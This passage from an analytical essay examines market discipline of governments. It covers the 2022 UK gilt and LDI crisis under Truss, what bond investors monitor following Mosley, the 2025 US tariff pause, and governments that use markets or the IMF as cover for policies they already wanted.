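This fraction is less certain than the price gap, because the gap compares some gilts with others, while the 15% fall is an average for all gilts. If forced sales had lowered the price only of the heavily owned gilts, and these were a third of the market, the sales would have lowered the average price by 2.3%, or about 15% of the total fall. Pinter and colleagues think the true share is more likely to be above half, because selling one gilt also lowers the price of similar ones, and their comparison doesn't capture this. They also found that average gilt prices moved closely with the gap from day to day. This supports their view, but bad fiscal news could have lowered all gilt prices and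 caused more forced sales on the same days.

In *What caused the LDI crisis?*, a summary for the Bank's staff blog, Pinter, Siriwardane and Walker write that the other half was likely due to fiscal policy. They calculated this half by subtracting the effect of the forced sales rather than by measuring the effect of fiscal policy directly, so it also includes the effect of rising interest rates abroad and any effect of the Bank's own plan to sell gilts.

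LDI funds sold gilts with a face value of £25.3 billion between the mini-budget and the end of October. *An anatomy of the 2022 gilt market crisis* (Pinter, 2023) counts a wider group that included pension schemes and insurers, and puts its net sales at more than £36 billion by 14 October. Three firms made over 70% of the group's sales to the main gilt dealers, so much of the selling came from a few large asset managers following the terms of their contracts.

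Most of these sales came after the worst of the price fall. Bank Underground's *Lifting the lid on a liquidity crisis* (2023) estimates that LDI investors had sold only about £6 billion, net, before the Bank stepped in. That was less than half a percent of all gilts, and should have raised the ten-year yield by about one basis point, by Turko and Preston's estimate of how yields normally respond to sales. But fund managers had warned the Bank of at least £50 billion of further sales, when long gilts normally traded £12 billion a day. Anyone who expected those sales had good reason to wait before buying.

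Hedge funds seem to have waited to buy. They had made money from the fall in gilts and could afford to buy sooner, but 44% of their purchases in the fortnight after the mini-budget came on the morning of 28 September, just before the Bank's announcement. Someone who bought long-dated gilts that morning could have sold them that evening for about 40% more. Pinter and colleagues suspect that the hedge funds were trying to buy at the lowest price, perhaps because they expected the Bank to intervene, but describe this evidence as indicative.

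Life insurers provide the best evidence that the funds' structure mattered. They held similar long-dated assets and paid nearly £70 billion in collateral on derivatives in the third quarter of 2022, yet they sold almost no gilts. Their debts were on their own balance sheets, so they could draw on everything they owned. LDI funds needed a pension scheme's approval to draw on the rest of its assets, even though the funds' debts never exceeded about a fifth of the combined assets of funds and schemes.

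In *Stable gilts and stable prices*, Bandera and Stevens reproduced the crisis in an economic model with LDI funds and slow-moving pension schemes. In the model, lending to the pension schemes helps if they pass the money on to the LDI funds as capital, but lending directly to the funds does not, because they are trying to reduce their debts. Loans to the schemes a quarter the size of the Bank's purchases would have worked about as well. A cash reserve equal to 2.75% of LDI assets would have prevented half of the extra fall in prices. These results suggest that the forced selling would have been cheap to prevent. They do not show what started the sell-off, because the model assumes the initial shock, which raises yields as a greater risk of default would.

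### What investors expected

Investors may have sold gilts without fearing a British default. Ilzetzki (2024) compares the yields on ordinary and index-linked gilts in *UK Financial Crisis of 2022*, a London School of Economics paper. The difference between these yields, a measure of expected inflation, fell at every horizon between 22 and 27 September. It should have risen if investors expected the government to inflate away its debt.

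Ilzetzki also argues that fear of outright default does not explain the rise in yields. He would expect that fear to raise long-term yields most, because a government is more likely to default at some point in the next ten years than in the next year. But inflation-adjusted yields rose most at short maturities. He concludes that investors expected the Bank of England to raise its interest rate further, to offset the inflation that tax cuts and transfers worth 5.5% of GDP would cause.

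The forced sales complicate this evidence. Pinter found that pension investors sold index-linked gilts of all maturities, but ordinary gilts only if they had more than ten years to run. At shorter maturities, their selling would have raised index-linked yields relative to ordinary ones, making expected inflation look lower than it was. The argument about default is also incomplete, because investors who fear an imminent default demand the highest yields on short-term debt. But hardly anyone thought Britain would default within two years. Yields on two-year ordinary gilts also rose sharply, although pension funds were not being forced to sell them, and the simplest explanation is that investors expected higher interest rates.

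On this reading, investors disliked the policy but trusted the Bank to respond to it. That trust did little to help Truss, because expected increases in the Bank's rate quickly affect households. Most British mortgages have a fixed rate for only two or five years, and Ilzetzki estimates that between a quarter and a third of borrowers have to refinance each year. Within days, some lenders stopped offering new mortgages. Voters therefore felt the effects of the sell-off long before it could add much to the government's interest bill.

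### The case against the Bank of England

"Markets didn't oust Truss, the Bank of England did", wrote Narayana Kocherlakota, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, in a Bloomberg article quoted in Reaction's *Did the Bank of England do for Truss*. He pointed out that in the three trading days from 23 September, the pound lost only 2.2% against the euro and leading British shares also lost 2.2%, while thirty-year gilts lost 23%. He blamed the fall in gilts mostly on regulators who had let pension funds borrow too much.

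He called this a hole in regulation that the Bank was "strangely unwilling to plug", according to Eastern Eye's *Liz Truss forced out by Bank of England, not markets*. He thought the decision to end the emergency purchases made Truss's downfall certain. Andrew Bailey, the Bank's governor, replied that he "vehemently" disagreed (Newsio's *Bank of England head Andrew Bailey denies role in Liz Truss’s downfall* (2022)).

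The complaint about regulation has some merit. In 2018 a Bank committee checked whether large pension schemes could meet collateral calls after a sudden rise of one percentage point in interest rates, but in September 2022 the thirty-year yield rose by 1.6 points in a few days. In a second letter to Parliament, Cunliffe (2022) acknowledged that the retailer Next had told the Bank in 2017 that higher rates might force LDI funds to sell assets, though the company thought the risk fairly low. But the Bank did not regulate the funds or the pension schemes directly. Two other British regulators supervised the schemes and the managers, and most of the funds were in Ireland and Luxembourg. In 2023 the same committee recommended that LDI funds be able to withstand a rise in yields of at least 2.5 points.

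Conway emphasises in *No-one played a blinder here* that the Bank chose the deadline itself. He thinks it was no coincidence that Kwarteng lost his job on the day the purchases ended. Pinter and colleagues defend a fixed end date because it gave pension trustees a reason to hurry. LDI funds raised tens of billions of pounds of new capital before the end date, but the deadline probably also bunched their sales together. The Bank bought £19.3 billion of gilts in total, most of them in the final week.

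The Bank could probably have kept buying gilts for a few more weeks without needing much higher interest rates. Bandera and Stevens estimate that its actual purchases, which it planned to reverse within months, required an interest rate only 1 to 5 basis points higher to prevent extra inflation. If the Bank had kept the gilts for much longer, the rate would have had to be 20 to 40 basis points higher.

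However, purchases on this scale were meant to stop a spiral of forced sales. The Bank might have had to buy far more to cancel out the effect of the tax cuts on yields as well, while it was raising its interest rate to bring down inflation of about 10%. Cunliffe told Parliament that the Bank was not trying to prevent gilt prices from adjusting to fiscal policy. Unlike the European Central Bank in Ireland and Cyprus, the Bank attached no policy conditions to its support, but the government was still exposed to higher yields because the Bank refused to hold them down indefinitely.

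### Why Truss still gave way

Forced sales alone do not explain why the government began to abandon its tax cuts. Kwarteng made his first concession on 3 October, after the Bank had stopped the sales and when yields were well below their peak. He agreed to keep the top rate of income tax, which did little to reduce borrowing because abolishing it would have cost only about £2 billion of the £45 billion in tax cuts. The concession mattered much more to Conservative MPs, many of whom did not want to defend a tax cut for the highest earners while the cost of living was rising.

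The corporation tax decision had more to do with investors. The Bank had steadied the market only temporarily, and by 11 October the discount on gilts that LDI funds owned was larger than before the Bank's first purchases. On 13 October, press reports that the government might change its plans helped bring the thirty-year yield down by about 26 basis points.

ConservativeHome's *The Truss government revisited, day thirty eight* (2023), which draws on a book by the journalists Harry Cole and James Heale, reports that the heads of the civil service and the Treasury told Truss to give up her corporation tax plan to restore Britain's credibility with investors. She was sceptical but agreed. This account of private advice is better evidence of market pressure than her statement that she had to "reassure the markets", which PoliticsHome's *Liz Truss U-Turns On Corporation Tax To Claw Back Trust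 On Economy* reported. But the same account describes political pressure. Graham Brady, who represented backbench Conservative MPs, urged her to sacrifice Kwarteng, and a poll found that 62% of people who had voted Conservative in 2019 thought the party had been wrong to choose her.

Truss had little chance of waiting out the pressure. Kwarteng had promised to publish the OBR's forecast on 31 October, which would have had to include both the tax cuts and the higher cost of borrowing. He would then have had to find spending cuts to offset them or show investors that debt would keep rising.

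The reaction to the two reversals in October suggests that investors cared about the size of the tax cuts. On 14 October yields fell before Truss spoke, then rose and ended the day higher, and GlobalCapital's *Bond markets reject Truss’s latest U-turn as QT looms* reported fears that Monday would be worse. But yields fell sharply on Monday 17 October, when Hunt withdrew most of the remaining tax cuts. That was the first trading day without the Bank's support, so the support cannot explain the fall, although the LDI funds' new capital may have helped.

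By that evening the British thirty-year yield was 60 basis points higher than on 22 September. Thirty-year yields had also risen by 42 basis points in Germany and 35 in the United States, so most of the increase specific to Britain had disappeared.

Truss has since cited Bank research on forced sales to argue that LDI was the main cause of the rise in yields. A former Bank official rejects that claim in Central Banking's *BoE and bond vigilantes 'not responsible for 2022 gilts crisis'*. The thirty-year yield rose more than twice as much in four days as in any earlier four-day period since 2000, apart from the days just before. Even if forced sales caused half of that rise, the other half would still have been a record.

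The two halves were also connected. LDI funds had become more fragile during September, when they borrowed more and gilt prices fell. Their gilt holdings rose from 1.9 times their capital to almost 2.4 times. But they started selling heavily only after the mini-budget, and without the tax cuts they would probably have had more time to raise capital. If the funds had not been in debt, the same tax cuts would have caused a smaller fall in gilt prices and no emergency at the Bank.

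The split doesn't show whether the fiscal half alone would have forced a reversal. If yields had risen more slowly and pension funds had not been threatened, Truss might have kept the corporation tax cut at least until the OBR's forecast. Europe Economics' *Did Liz Truss Crash the Economy* (2025) defends her by arguing that the market turmoil did no lasting economic damage. That may be true, but it is weak evidence that the policy was safe, because the government abandoned most of it within weeks.

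Of the cases so far, this one comes closest to meeting all five conditions for market discipline. Truss had campaigned on tax cuts, gilts fell within hours of the announcement, and she gave up most of the cuts although she still wanted them. The case may not meet the condition that the cost be too great for the government to absorb, because the Bank of England had dealt with the immediate danger to pension funds and the Treasury could have paid the higher interest for some time. But Truss could not survive the loss of support among her own MPs, which rising mortgage rates and the sight of an emergency rescue had hastened.

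The pension funds had made no demands of Liz Truss. Most pension schemes were better able to pay their pensioners after yields rose, because their liabilities had fallen in value by more than their assets.

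## Which policies investors react to

In rich democracies, investors who are free to keep or sell a government's bonds watch very few of its policies. Layna Mosley's *Room to Move* (2000) concluded that bond investors put strong but narrow pressure on these governments. They care about inflation, the deficit as a share of GDP and a few other totals, but pay little attention to how a government divides its spending between, say, pensions, schools and the army. British pension funds did not have the same freedom in 2022, when they sold gilts because they needed cash, whatever they thought of the government.

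Mosley, an American political scientist, interviewed people who worked in financial markets about what they looked at. She then compared interest rates across developed democracies and over time to see whether they moved with the things investors had mentioned. She found no sign that governments that spent heavily on welfare paid more to borrow than others with the same inflation and deficit, which would be expected if investors disliked welfare spending in itself.

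### Why investors watch so few figures

A bond pays the same amount whether the government spends the money on hospitals or tanks. Its holder loses if the government fails to repay, or if inflation reduces what the repayment will buy. A large deficit can make both more likely. Most other policies matter to a bondholder only if they affect one of these risks. In *The devils we forgot to model*, a September 2026 OMFIF essay, the economist Biagio Bossone similarly argues that today's global investors consider a country's prospects only as far as they affect repayment.

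Information also costs money. Suppose an investor studies a rich country's budget in detail and corrects an estimate of its yearly default risk from 0.2% to 0.1%. If a default would cost 40% of the investment, the correction is worth 0.04 percentage points of yield, or $4,000 a year on a $10 million holding, which is much less than an analyst's salary. In a poorer country, the same work might change the estimate from 5% to 4%, which is worth $40,000 a year on the same holding. An investor who holds the bonds of twenty rich countries can sensibly rely on a few published figures that are easy to compare.

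Investors therefore examine developing countries more broadly, as Mosley argued in *Global Capital and National Governments* (2003). Cormier and Naqvi's *Delegating Discipline* lists what other researchers think investors monitor there, including growth, debt, the government's ideology, and how democratic and transparent the country is.

Brazil's 2002 election shows how much ideology can matter to investors. As the left-wing candidate Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva led the polls, the spread between yields on Brazil's dollar bonds and US government bonds rose from about 7 percentage points in the spring to more than 20 in the autumn, before he had taken office. Investors worried about his ideology mainly because it suggested he might not repay Brazil's debt. Lula promised to respect contracts and keep a primary surplus, and the spread fell steeply after he kept his word. He could still pursue much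 of his social policy, including larger cash payments to poor families.

### Foreign and domestic investors

Mosley's finding concerns what investors respond to, but governments may also respond differently to the same rise in yields, depending on who owns their debt. Rommerskirchen (2019), in *Foreign bond investors and market discipline*, studied 12 rich countries between 1981 and 2008, including Britain, France, Italy, Japan and Sweden. She measured each country's spread over US government bonds and the tax rises and spending cuts its government made to reduce the deficit. Spreads and budgets affect each other within the same year, so she estimated both effects together.

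When spreads were one percentage point wider, governments on average made extra tax rises and spending cuts worth about 0.17% of GDP that year. In election years, they made smaller tax rises and spending cuts, by about the same amount. Left-wing and right-wing governments did not differ detectably.

Governments responded more strongly to rising spreads where foreigners owned more of their debt. Rommerskirchen's estimates imply that a one-point rise in the spread led to savings of about 0.18% of GDP when foreigners owned 20% of the bonds, and about 0.38% when they owned 60%. She found no clear response when foreigners owned less than 10%, as in Japan for much of the period. The average foreign share in these countries rose from 9.5% in 1980 to 45% in 2009, so by this measure governments became more sensitive to their bond markets.

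Yet Rommerskirchen found no evidence that the foreign share affected how strongly spreads reacted to debt. Governments may have feared foreign investors more than market prices justified. They also had practical reasons to treat foreign and domestic investors differently, since a government can press its own banks to buy bonds and recovers in tax some of the interest it pays to residents. The evidence for the difference is fairly weak, since the estimate is significant only at the 10% level.

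Johnston and Johnson, in *Bent into Submission*, give more weight to domestic investors. They studied two populist governments that had publicly attacked foreign investors. In Italy's 2018 budget dispute, the coalition largely held out while foreigners sold its bonds. But when it sold bonds to Italian savers on 22 November, it raised only about a quarter of what it had expected, and the next day it said there was "room for dialogue" with the European Commission.

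The Commission had threatened its disciplinary procedure only the day before the sale, so that threat may also explain the government's retreat. Foreign investors were also partly responsible for the government's dependence on domestic buyers, because their selling had left Italian banks holding more of its bonds. Johnston and Johnson overstate the retreat when they add that the coalition abandoned its promise to undo earlier pension reforms. The coalition did introduce early retirement in 2019, though only as a temporary scheme.

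In Hungary, Viktor Orbán deliberately reduced his government's reliance on foreign lenders, whose share of its debt fell from nearly 65% in 2011 to just over 30% in late 2020. When inflation rose in 2021 and 2022, Hungarian banks and households became reluctant to buy bonds in forints. Orbán had promised generous spending before the April 2022 election, but that summer his government raised taxes and cut energy subsidies. It also sold more bonds abroad, where investors bought them readily.

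Orbán was under pressure both from investors and from the risk that Hungary would lose European Union funds. Investors objected mainly to inflation, which is on Mosley's short list. Once inflation began to fall in 2023, the government used taxes and regulation to push households and banks back into government bonds. The government had needed domestic investors more than foreign ones, but it could also coerce them more easily.

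Rommerskirchen's result is an average over many mostly ordinary years, so these two cases don't refute it. In both countries, foreign investors had already sold or the government had reduced its reliance on them. The most influential investors are probably those a government would find hardest to replace, wherever they live.

### Bond indexes

Many funds that lend to developing countries hardly assess individual governments. They follow an index, a published list of bonds that gives each country a weight. Cormier and Naqvi studied JP Morgan's EMBIG Diversified, the most widely used index for these countries' dollar bonds. In 2018, investors with at least $306 billion in total formally tracked it.

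A country qualifies for the index if its income and credit rating are below certain ceilings and it has issued a bond of at least $500 million. There is no minimum credit rating. Countries with more debt outstanding receive larger weights, within limits, so borrowing more can attract more money from funds that copy the index, which is nearly the opposite of market discipline.

Cormier and Naqvi measured how much of 60 developing countries' foreign borrowing came from bonds rather than official lenders between 1990 and 2015. For countries outside the index, each extra percentage point on the deficit lowered the bond share by about 0.8 points, and a newly elected left-wing government lowered it by about 7 points. Neither had a clear effect for countries in the index.

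The estimates for countries in the index are imprecise, so the effect of a left-wing government may not differ between the groups. The evidence on deficits is firmer. The larger a country's weight in the index, the less a deficit reduced its bond borrowing, and Cormier and Naqvi found a clear reduction only at weights under 2%. These findings are about how much governments borrowed. The results for yields were inconsistent, so bad policies may still have raised the interest rates that governments in the index paid.

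Governments adapt to the index's rules. In March 2015 Armenia wanted to raise $300 million, but it issued a $500 million bond so that the bond would qualify for the index, and bought back $200 million of older debt. The rules can also change for reasons unrelated to a borrower's policies. In 2019 JP Morgan admitted the rich Gulf states after pressure from asset managers. This reduced the weights of countries already in the index, so funds had reason to sell some of those countries' bonds.

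### The American tariffs of April 2025

On 2 April 2025 Donald Trump announced tariffs on imports from almost every country. A sell-off in US government bonds, or Treasuries, seems to have helped change this policy, even though trade policy is not on Mosley's short list.

At first investors sold shares and bought Treasuries, as they usually do when they expect a slump. The ten-year yield fell from about 4.2% to as low as 3.9% on 4 April, according to Liberty Street Economics, the New York Fed's research blog. It then rose quickly, passing 4.51% on 9 April, according to NBC Miami's *10-year Treasury yield pulls back after light March inflation report* (2025). High duties on 56 countries and the European Union took effect that day. Trump announced a pause about 13 hours later, according to InvestmentNews' *Bond markets are reacting violently to tariff pause*. He suspended most of the higher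 duties for 90 days.

Trump gave more than one explanation for the pause. He said people were getting "a little bit yippy, a little bit afraid" (PolitiFact, *What is the bond market and why is it so important*). He also said he had been watching the bond market, which he called "very tricky", and that people were getting "a little queasy" (NBC Miami). Jeremy Stein, a Harvard economist and former Federal Reserve governor, had "little doubt" that worries about the bond market drove the pause (Stein, 2025).

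But the S&P 500 share index had also fallen 19% from its February peak, and business leaders were pressing Trump to retreat. He tolerated falling share prices for several days, then retreated soon after bonds fell too. That timing fits Stein's view, but it would also fit if Trump was becoming less willing to resist as the losses grew. The bond sell-off probably made the pause come sooner.

The extra interest alone was affordable. By 11 April long-term yields were about 0.3 percentage points higher than on 2 April, according to the New York Fed. With government debt held by the public at around 100% of GDP, a rise of that size would add about 0.3% of GDP a year to interest costs, but only after several years of refinancing. Officials had more reason to fear that the bond market would stop working properly, as it had in March 2020. Liberty Street Economics found that trading costs rose notably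 after 2 April, but much less than in 2020.

The retreat was also smaller than it looked. Trump kept a 10% tariff on most imports and raised the rate on China to 125%. *Tariff War Shock and the Convenience Yield of US Treasuries* (Acharya and Laarits, 2025) cites a calculation that the day's changes raised the average tariff by 4.5 percentage points. If investors simply wanted lower tariffs, they did not get them. The ten-year Treasury yield reached 4.59% on 11 April, two days after the pause, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Treasuries fall with key gauge of risk reaching decade high* (2025).

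### What were investors objecting to?

The bond market's measure of expected inflation over ten years fell after 2 April, while yields adjusted for inflation soared, BNN Bloomberg reported. This suggests that inflation was not the main reason long-term yields rose, even though tariffs raise prices. Investors did worry that a short burst of inflation would stop the Federal Reserve from cutting its interest rate, but that mainly affected short-term bonds.

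The deficit is not a good explanation either, because tariffs bring in revenue. By April 2026 they were raising $24 billion a month, about three times as much as a year earlier. A recession would have reduced revenue from other taxes, so the effect on the deficit was uncertain. Acharya and Laarits found that fear of default played at most a minor part.

Georgetown University's *What is the Bond Market Telling Us* (2025) attributes most of the rise in yields to the term premium, the extra return investors want for holding a long bond instead of a series of short ones. This premium rose by 44 basis points after the tariff announcement. The dollar fell at the same time, although higher yields normally attract money from abroad. The term premium is calculated by subtracting expected short-term interest rates from the yield, so it does not show what investors feared.

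Acharya and Laarits explain part of the rise. Investors usually accept a slightly lower yield on Treasuries because they are safe and easy to sell, especially in a crisis. To measure this benefit, Acharya and Laarits compared an ordinary Treasury with a copy made from an inflation-linked Treasury and a contract that swaps the inflation payments for fixed ones. The two promise the same payments, so the difference in yield is what investors give up to own the ordinary bond.

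For ten-year Treasuries, this gap had averaged about 24 basis points since 2005. Between the end of March and 10 April it fell by almost 10 basis points and became negative. That fall accounts for perhaps a third of the rise in long-term yields. In April foreigners withdrew $47 billion from long-term Treasuries, instead of adding about that much as they normally would. The gap for two-year Treasuries widened. Investors still trusted the United States to repay them soon, but had become less sure that its long bonds would hold their value in a crisis.

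Some of the selling was forced by losing bets and had little to do with any judgement of the United States. The New York Fed described investors who had borrowed heavily to bet that Treasury yields would fall relative to the rates on interest-rate swaps, contracts that exchange fixed payments for variable ones. When the bet lost money, they had to sell long-term Treasuries quickly, which probably pushed yields up further.

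This evidence suggests that investors were reacting to what the tariffs might do to the value of dollar assets, and to other investors' selling, rather than defending free trade. Acharya and Laarits found a very similar change in Treasury pricing in the spring of 2026, during the conflict with Iran, though expected inflation played a larger part then. A policy outside Mosley's list can therefore move yields if it is large and surprising enough to affect something bondholders care about. For the United States, that includes its bonds' reputation as a safe place for the world's savings.

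Investors were much more tolerant of the deficit, even though it is on the list. In July 2025 Trump signed large tax cuts, and forecasters expected deficits of about 6% of GDP for years. In a later essay, *Exorbitant Politics*, Mosley observes that markets had done little to make the United States borrow less, because investors saw no real alternative to the dollar. She warns that political interference with the Federal Reserve, the courts or official statistics could change this. Market pressure over deficits is therefore stronger in some rich democracies than in others, even if investors everywhere watch the same figure.

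### Choosing between taxes and cuts

If investors care mainly about the size of a deficit, a government under pressure can still choose how to reduce it, as Sweden did in the 1990s. Sweden's deficit exceeded 10% of GDP in 1993. In the summer of 1994, the head of Skandia, a large Swedish insurer, said the company would stop buying government bonds until politicians dealt with the deficit. The Social Democrats won the election that September and eliminated the deficit within four years.

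Tax rises provided about half of the deficit reduction. The government raised the national income tax on high earners from 20% to 25%, and cut sickness and unemployment benefits from 80% to 75% of previous earnings. It later restored the benefits to 80%. Investors had made a large deficit very expensive, but Sweden kept its welfare state, and public spending was still well over half of GDP in 1998, among the highest shares in the world.

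Clinton's 1993 package relied more on tax increases than on spending cuts. In Britain in 2022, by contrast, investors reacted badly to unfunded tax cuts that favoured companies and high earners. Their reaction would be unexpected if investors simply rewarded right-wing policies.

More detailed demands have usually come from official lenders and central banks. Trichet and Draghi asked Italy in 2011 for particular changes to pensions and employment law, and Greece's creditors specified rates of value-added tax. Investors cannot make such specific requests by selling bonds. When ministers say that "the markets" require them to cut a particular benefit, the choice of that cut is usually their own.

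A government's freedom to choose between spending cuts and tax rises has limits, because investors care whether savings will last and some economists think cuts last longer. Alberto Alesina and Roberto Perotti, for example, found in a 1995 study that rich countries reduced their deficits more durably when they cut welfare payments and public-sector wages. An investor who accepts this has a reason to prefer cuts. Some taxes also affect bondholders directly, such as those on bond interest or on the banks that buy government bonds.

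Bond investors do not represent all owners of capital. A company deciding where to build a factory may care a great deal about corporation tax, wages and employment law. The kind of constraint Block and Lindblom described can still apply to these policies even when bondholders are indifferent to them.

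## Governments that cite the markets for policies they already wanted

Investors who want a smaller deficit rarely care which benefit a government cuts, but a minister who has chosen one gains by saying that the markets forced the cut. Voters may blame someone else, rebels in the governing party may give in, and later governments may find the policy hard to undo. Some governments have sought out the market pressure that they later cited as their reason. If a government would have adopted a policy anyway, the episode does not meet the last condition for market discipline, even if ministers blame investors.

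### Why ministers say they had no choice

Weaver (1986) argues in *The Politics of Blame Avoidance* that politicians care more about avoiding blame for unpopular actions than about winning credit for popular ones. He attributes this to voters' "negativity bias", their tendency to react more strongly to losses than to gains. If a £200 tax rise loses more votes than a £200 tax cut wins, a minister who has to raise taxes will look for a scapegoat or try to pass the decision to someone else.

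Governments can easily blame bond investors for their policies because thousands of bondholders have no common spokesman to contradict them. The IMF, by contrast, can publish its conditions and correct a minister who exaggerates them.

Shifting blame doesn't always work. In experiments, Miller and Reeves (*Pass the Buck or the Buck Stops Here?*) found that leaders facing a crisis did better by accepting responsibility, because people then thought more highly of their leadership. Vreeland (2003) points out in *The IMF and Economic Development* that voters also have to believe the excuse, so a government they distrust gains less from it. Opponents may also accuse the government of selling out the country to foreigners.

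Outside pressure can also help a leader win over colleagues. *Diplomacy and domestic politics* (Putnam, 1988) describes international bargaining as a game on two levels, in which leaders negotiate both with other governments and with the parties, ministries and interest groups whose support they need at home. A deal abroad sometimes lets leaders do what they "privately wish to do" but cannot get accepted domestically.

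Putnam's main example is a summit in Bonn in 1978, where the German chancellor, Helmut Schmidt, agreed to a fiscal stimulus worth 1% of national income. Some of his own officials had argued for a stimulus months earlier, but had little hope of overcoming the finance ministry, the central bank and a coalition partner. Schmidt appeared to be giving in to foreign demands, but his closest advisers suspected that he had let himself be pushed into a policy he favoured. The foreign pressure was for more borrowing, so the tactic is not limited to austerity.

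### Governments that sought IMF conditions

The usual explanation of IMF programmes is that governments accept the conditions because they need the money. Vreeland (2004), in *Institutional Determinants of IMF Agreements*, argues that some also want the conditions. A finance minister can sign an agreement without the legislature's approval, even if the legislature must later vote for the policies in it. If the legislature then rejects them, the country may lose the loan, a deal with its other creditors and some private investment.

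Suppose a coalition party expects the government's spending cuts to cost its supporters $300 million. It would reject the cuts in an ordinary budget. But if an IMF agreement requires them, and the party thinks breaking the agreement would cost its supporters $400 million, it votes for the cuts, though it dislikes them as much as before. The government invited this pressure, but the party still faces a real cost if it votes against them.

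Uruguay signed an IMF agreement in 1990 although it had ample foreign reserves and surpluses in its current account and its overall balance of payments. It had the least need for a loan of all the countries in IMF programmes between 1952 and 2000, according to *Why do governments and the IMF enter into agreements?* (2003), which draws on 7,011 yearly observations. The president, Luis Alberto Lacalle, wanted economic reforms that his coalition partner and eventually his own party opposed. The legislature reluctantly passed measures the IMF demanded, and Uruguay recorded the largest budget surplus in its history. Lacalle did not get his whole programme.

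In Nigeria in 1983, President Shehu Shagari declared that the IMF would not dictate to his country, but officials in his administration privately said they wanted the IMF's conditions to "get the alibis to persuade the politicians". The talks broke down over devaluation. A dictatorship soon replaced Shagari's government and, with no legislature to persuade, adopted most of the reforms he had wanted without an IMF agreement.

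These cases show that governments sometimes want conditions imposed on them, but not how often. To investigate that, Vreeland used data from 1975 to 1996 and counted each country's "veto players", those whose agreement a policy change requires, such as a president, a legislative chamber or a coalition party. With economic factors such as reserves and debt payments held constant, the estimated probability of being in an IMF programme rose from 0.41 with one veto player to 0.56 with two, peaked at 0.63 with three and fell to 0.53 with five. Vreeland attributes the fall to the IMF avoiding governments too divided to deliver what they promise.

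This pattern fits the idea that leaders use the IMF against domestic opponents. But a count of veto players doesn't measure what leaders wanted, and divided governments may have needed loans for reasons that don't show up in the economic figures. Countries with low reserves or heavy debt payments were also more likely to be in IMF programmes, so the need for money mattered.

### Italy's "external constraint"

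Italian officials turned outside pressure into a long-term strategy, which became known as the *vincolo esterno*, or external constraint. Dyson and Featherstone (1996), in *Italy and EMU as a 'Vincolo Esterno'*, examine Italy's part in negotiating the Maastricht Treaty of 1992, which set the terms for a single European currency. A small group of officials did most of the work, with limited involvement by ministers. They believed that only discipline from abroad could overcome the political parties' domination of government. Guido Carli, the treasury minister, later wrote that he had seen the treaty as a chance to liberalise the economy without openly fighting the largest parties, according to Baccaro and D'Antoni (2020), in *Has the “External Constraint” Contributed to Italy’s Stagnation?*

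An earlier attempt at home had largely failed. In 1981 the treasury minister and the governor of the Bank of Italy agreed, in an exchange of letters that parliament never debated, that the Bank would no longer have to buy government bonds left unsold at auction. They hoped this would force politicians to reduce the deficit. But politicians kept running primary deficits, and interest rates rose around the world. Government debt grew from 60% of GDP in 1981 to 91% in 1987, mostly because of interest payments.

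The Maastricht rules worked better, partly because Italians strongly supported European integration. To join the euro, Italy had to cut its deficit from 6.6% of GDP in 1996 to below 3%. The government introduced a special "tax for Europe", and Italy joined in 1999.

Pensions are a harder test of the strategy, because Italian governments had tried and failed to cut them throughout the 1980s. Jessoula (2012) found that external pressure was necessary for the reforms of the 1990s but not sufficient. In 1992, after investors had forced a devaluation of the lira, the trade unions accepted a pension reform from Giuliano Amato's government. In 1994 Silvio Berlusconi cited European constraints to justify his own plan, but union protests defeated it. In 1995 Lamberto Dini's government used the same constraints, along with market pressure, to persuade the unions to accept another reform. Berlusconi's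 plan would have quickly reduced the benefits of pensioners and older workers, whom Amato and Dini largely protected by making younger people bear the cost.

After Italy joined the euro, the pressure eased. A 2004 law would have raised the minimum age for one type of early pension from 57 to 60 in January 2008. A new centre-left government reduced that increase to one year, with smaller rises to follow.

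A constraint that one government welcomes may bind a later government that doesn't want it. Berlusconi had no lira to devalue in 2011 because his predecessors had given it up. Baccaro and D'Antoni conclude that the strategy probably deepened Italy's long economic stagnation, though it could have produced better results if it had been managed better.

### Telling cover from constraint

The most useful evidence of whether markets forced a policy is what leaders wanted before the pressure began. If they were already arguing for the policy in private, as Schmidt's officials were, they probably used the pressure as an excuse. But they may have favoured the policy because they expected the pressure. Ministers also disagree with one another, so Putnam suggests treating "the state" as a plural noun.

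A government that goes further than its creditors ask probably has reasons of its own. It may also be trying to impress private lenders, a possibility Vreeland mentions. Comparing a government's policies with its creditors' demands requires creditors who have stated those demands, so the method suits the IMF or the ECB better than bondholders.

What a government does after market pressure eases is also evidence of whether it wanted a policy, because governments are more likely to keep policies they wanted than those they accepted reluctantly. However, ministers may keep a policy they dislike because they fear the pressure will return, and the government that loosens a policy is often not the one that adopted it. For example, the Italian coalition that softened the pension rules in 2007 had opposed them in 2004.

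A minister using the markets as cover for a policy is better off if officials don't cost the alternatives, whereas one trying to escape market pressure has good reason to ask them to. In September 2026 the campaigning website Tax Research UK attacked a Financial Times editorial that, by its account, wanted the British government to respond to higher gilt yields by restraining pensions and social security. One of the website's alternatives was for the Bank of England to pay commercial banks less interest on part of their deposits with it, saving over £10 billion a year. This could weaken the Bank's control of interest rates, and other proposals, such as ordering the Bank to cut its rate, risk higher inflation. But saving £10 billion at the banks' expense would reduce borrowing as much as cutting benefits by £10 billion, so a minister who preferred the benefit cut would need a reason other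 than the size of the deficit.

Private records can show that ministers' beliefs differ from what they say in public. One of Schmidt's aides privately described an argument the chancellor had made in public as "not intellectually valid, but politically useful". Shagari defied the IMF in public but privately wanted its conditions. Private records that match public statements are weaker evidence of what ministers believed, because officials may also exaggerate a danger in private to win an argument with colleagues.

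### Britain, France and Italy again

The tests give mixed results for Britain in 1976. The Treasury had wanted spending cuts before the crisis, but most of the cabinet had not. Denis Healey also bargained the lenders down to smaller cuts, which he had little reason to do if he wanted only an excuse for cutting.

Markets seem more like a real constraint in the French case of 1983, because austerity began only once the franc was under pressure, and private files show the same worry about reserves that officials expressed in public. The evidence that France had no alternative is weaker, since nobody had worked out in detail what floating the franc would involve.

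Mario Monti's government reformed Italy's pensions in December 2011 under new pressure, but it also drew on old plans. The reform accelerated changes that Italy had legislated in the 1990s (Barr and Diamond 2015, *Italy's pension reforms*). It also went further than the ECB had asked in its letter that August. The ECB wanted stricter rules for "seniority pensions", which let people retire early after enough years of contributions. Monti's government abolished them and created a narrower route that required about 42 years of contributions. Yields had risen since August, however, so he may have been trying to reassure investors.

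Parliament passed these changes within weeks, after years of delaying similar ones. According to Jessoula, the unions had protected older workers in the 1990s but had little influence in 2011, and external pressure may by then have become enough to bring about reform. The main changes outlasted the crisis, although a later coalition temporarily allowed earlier retirement.

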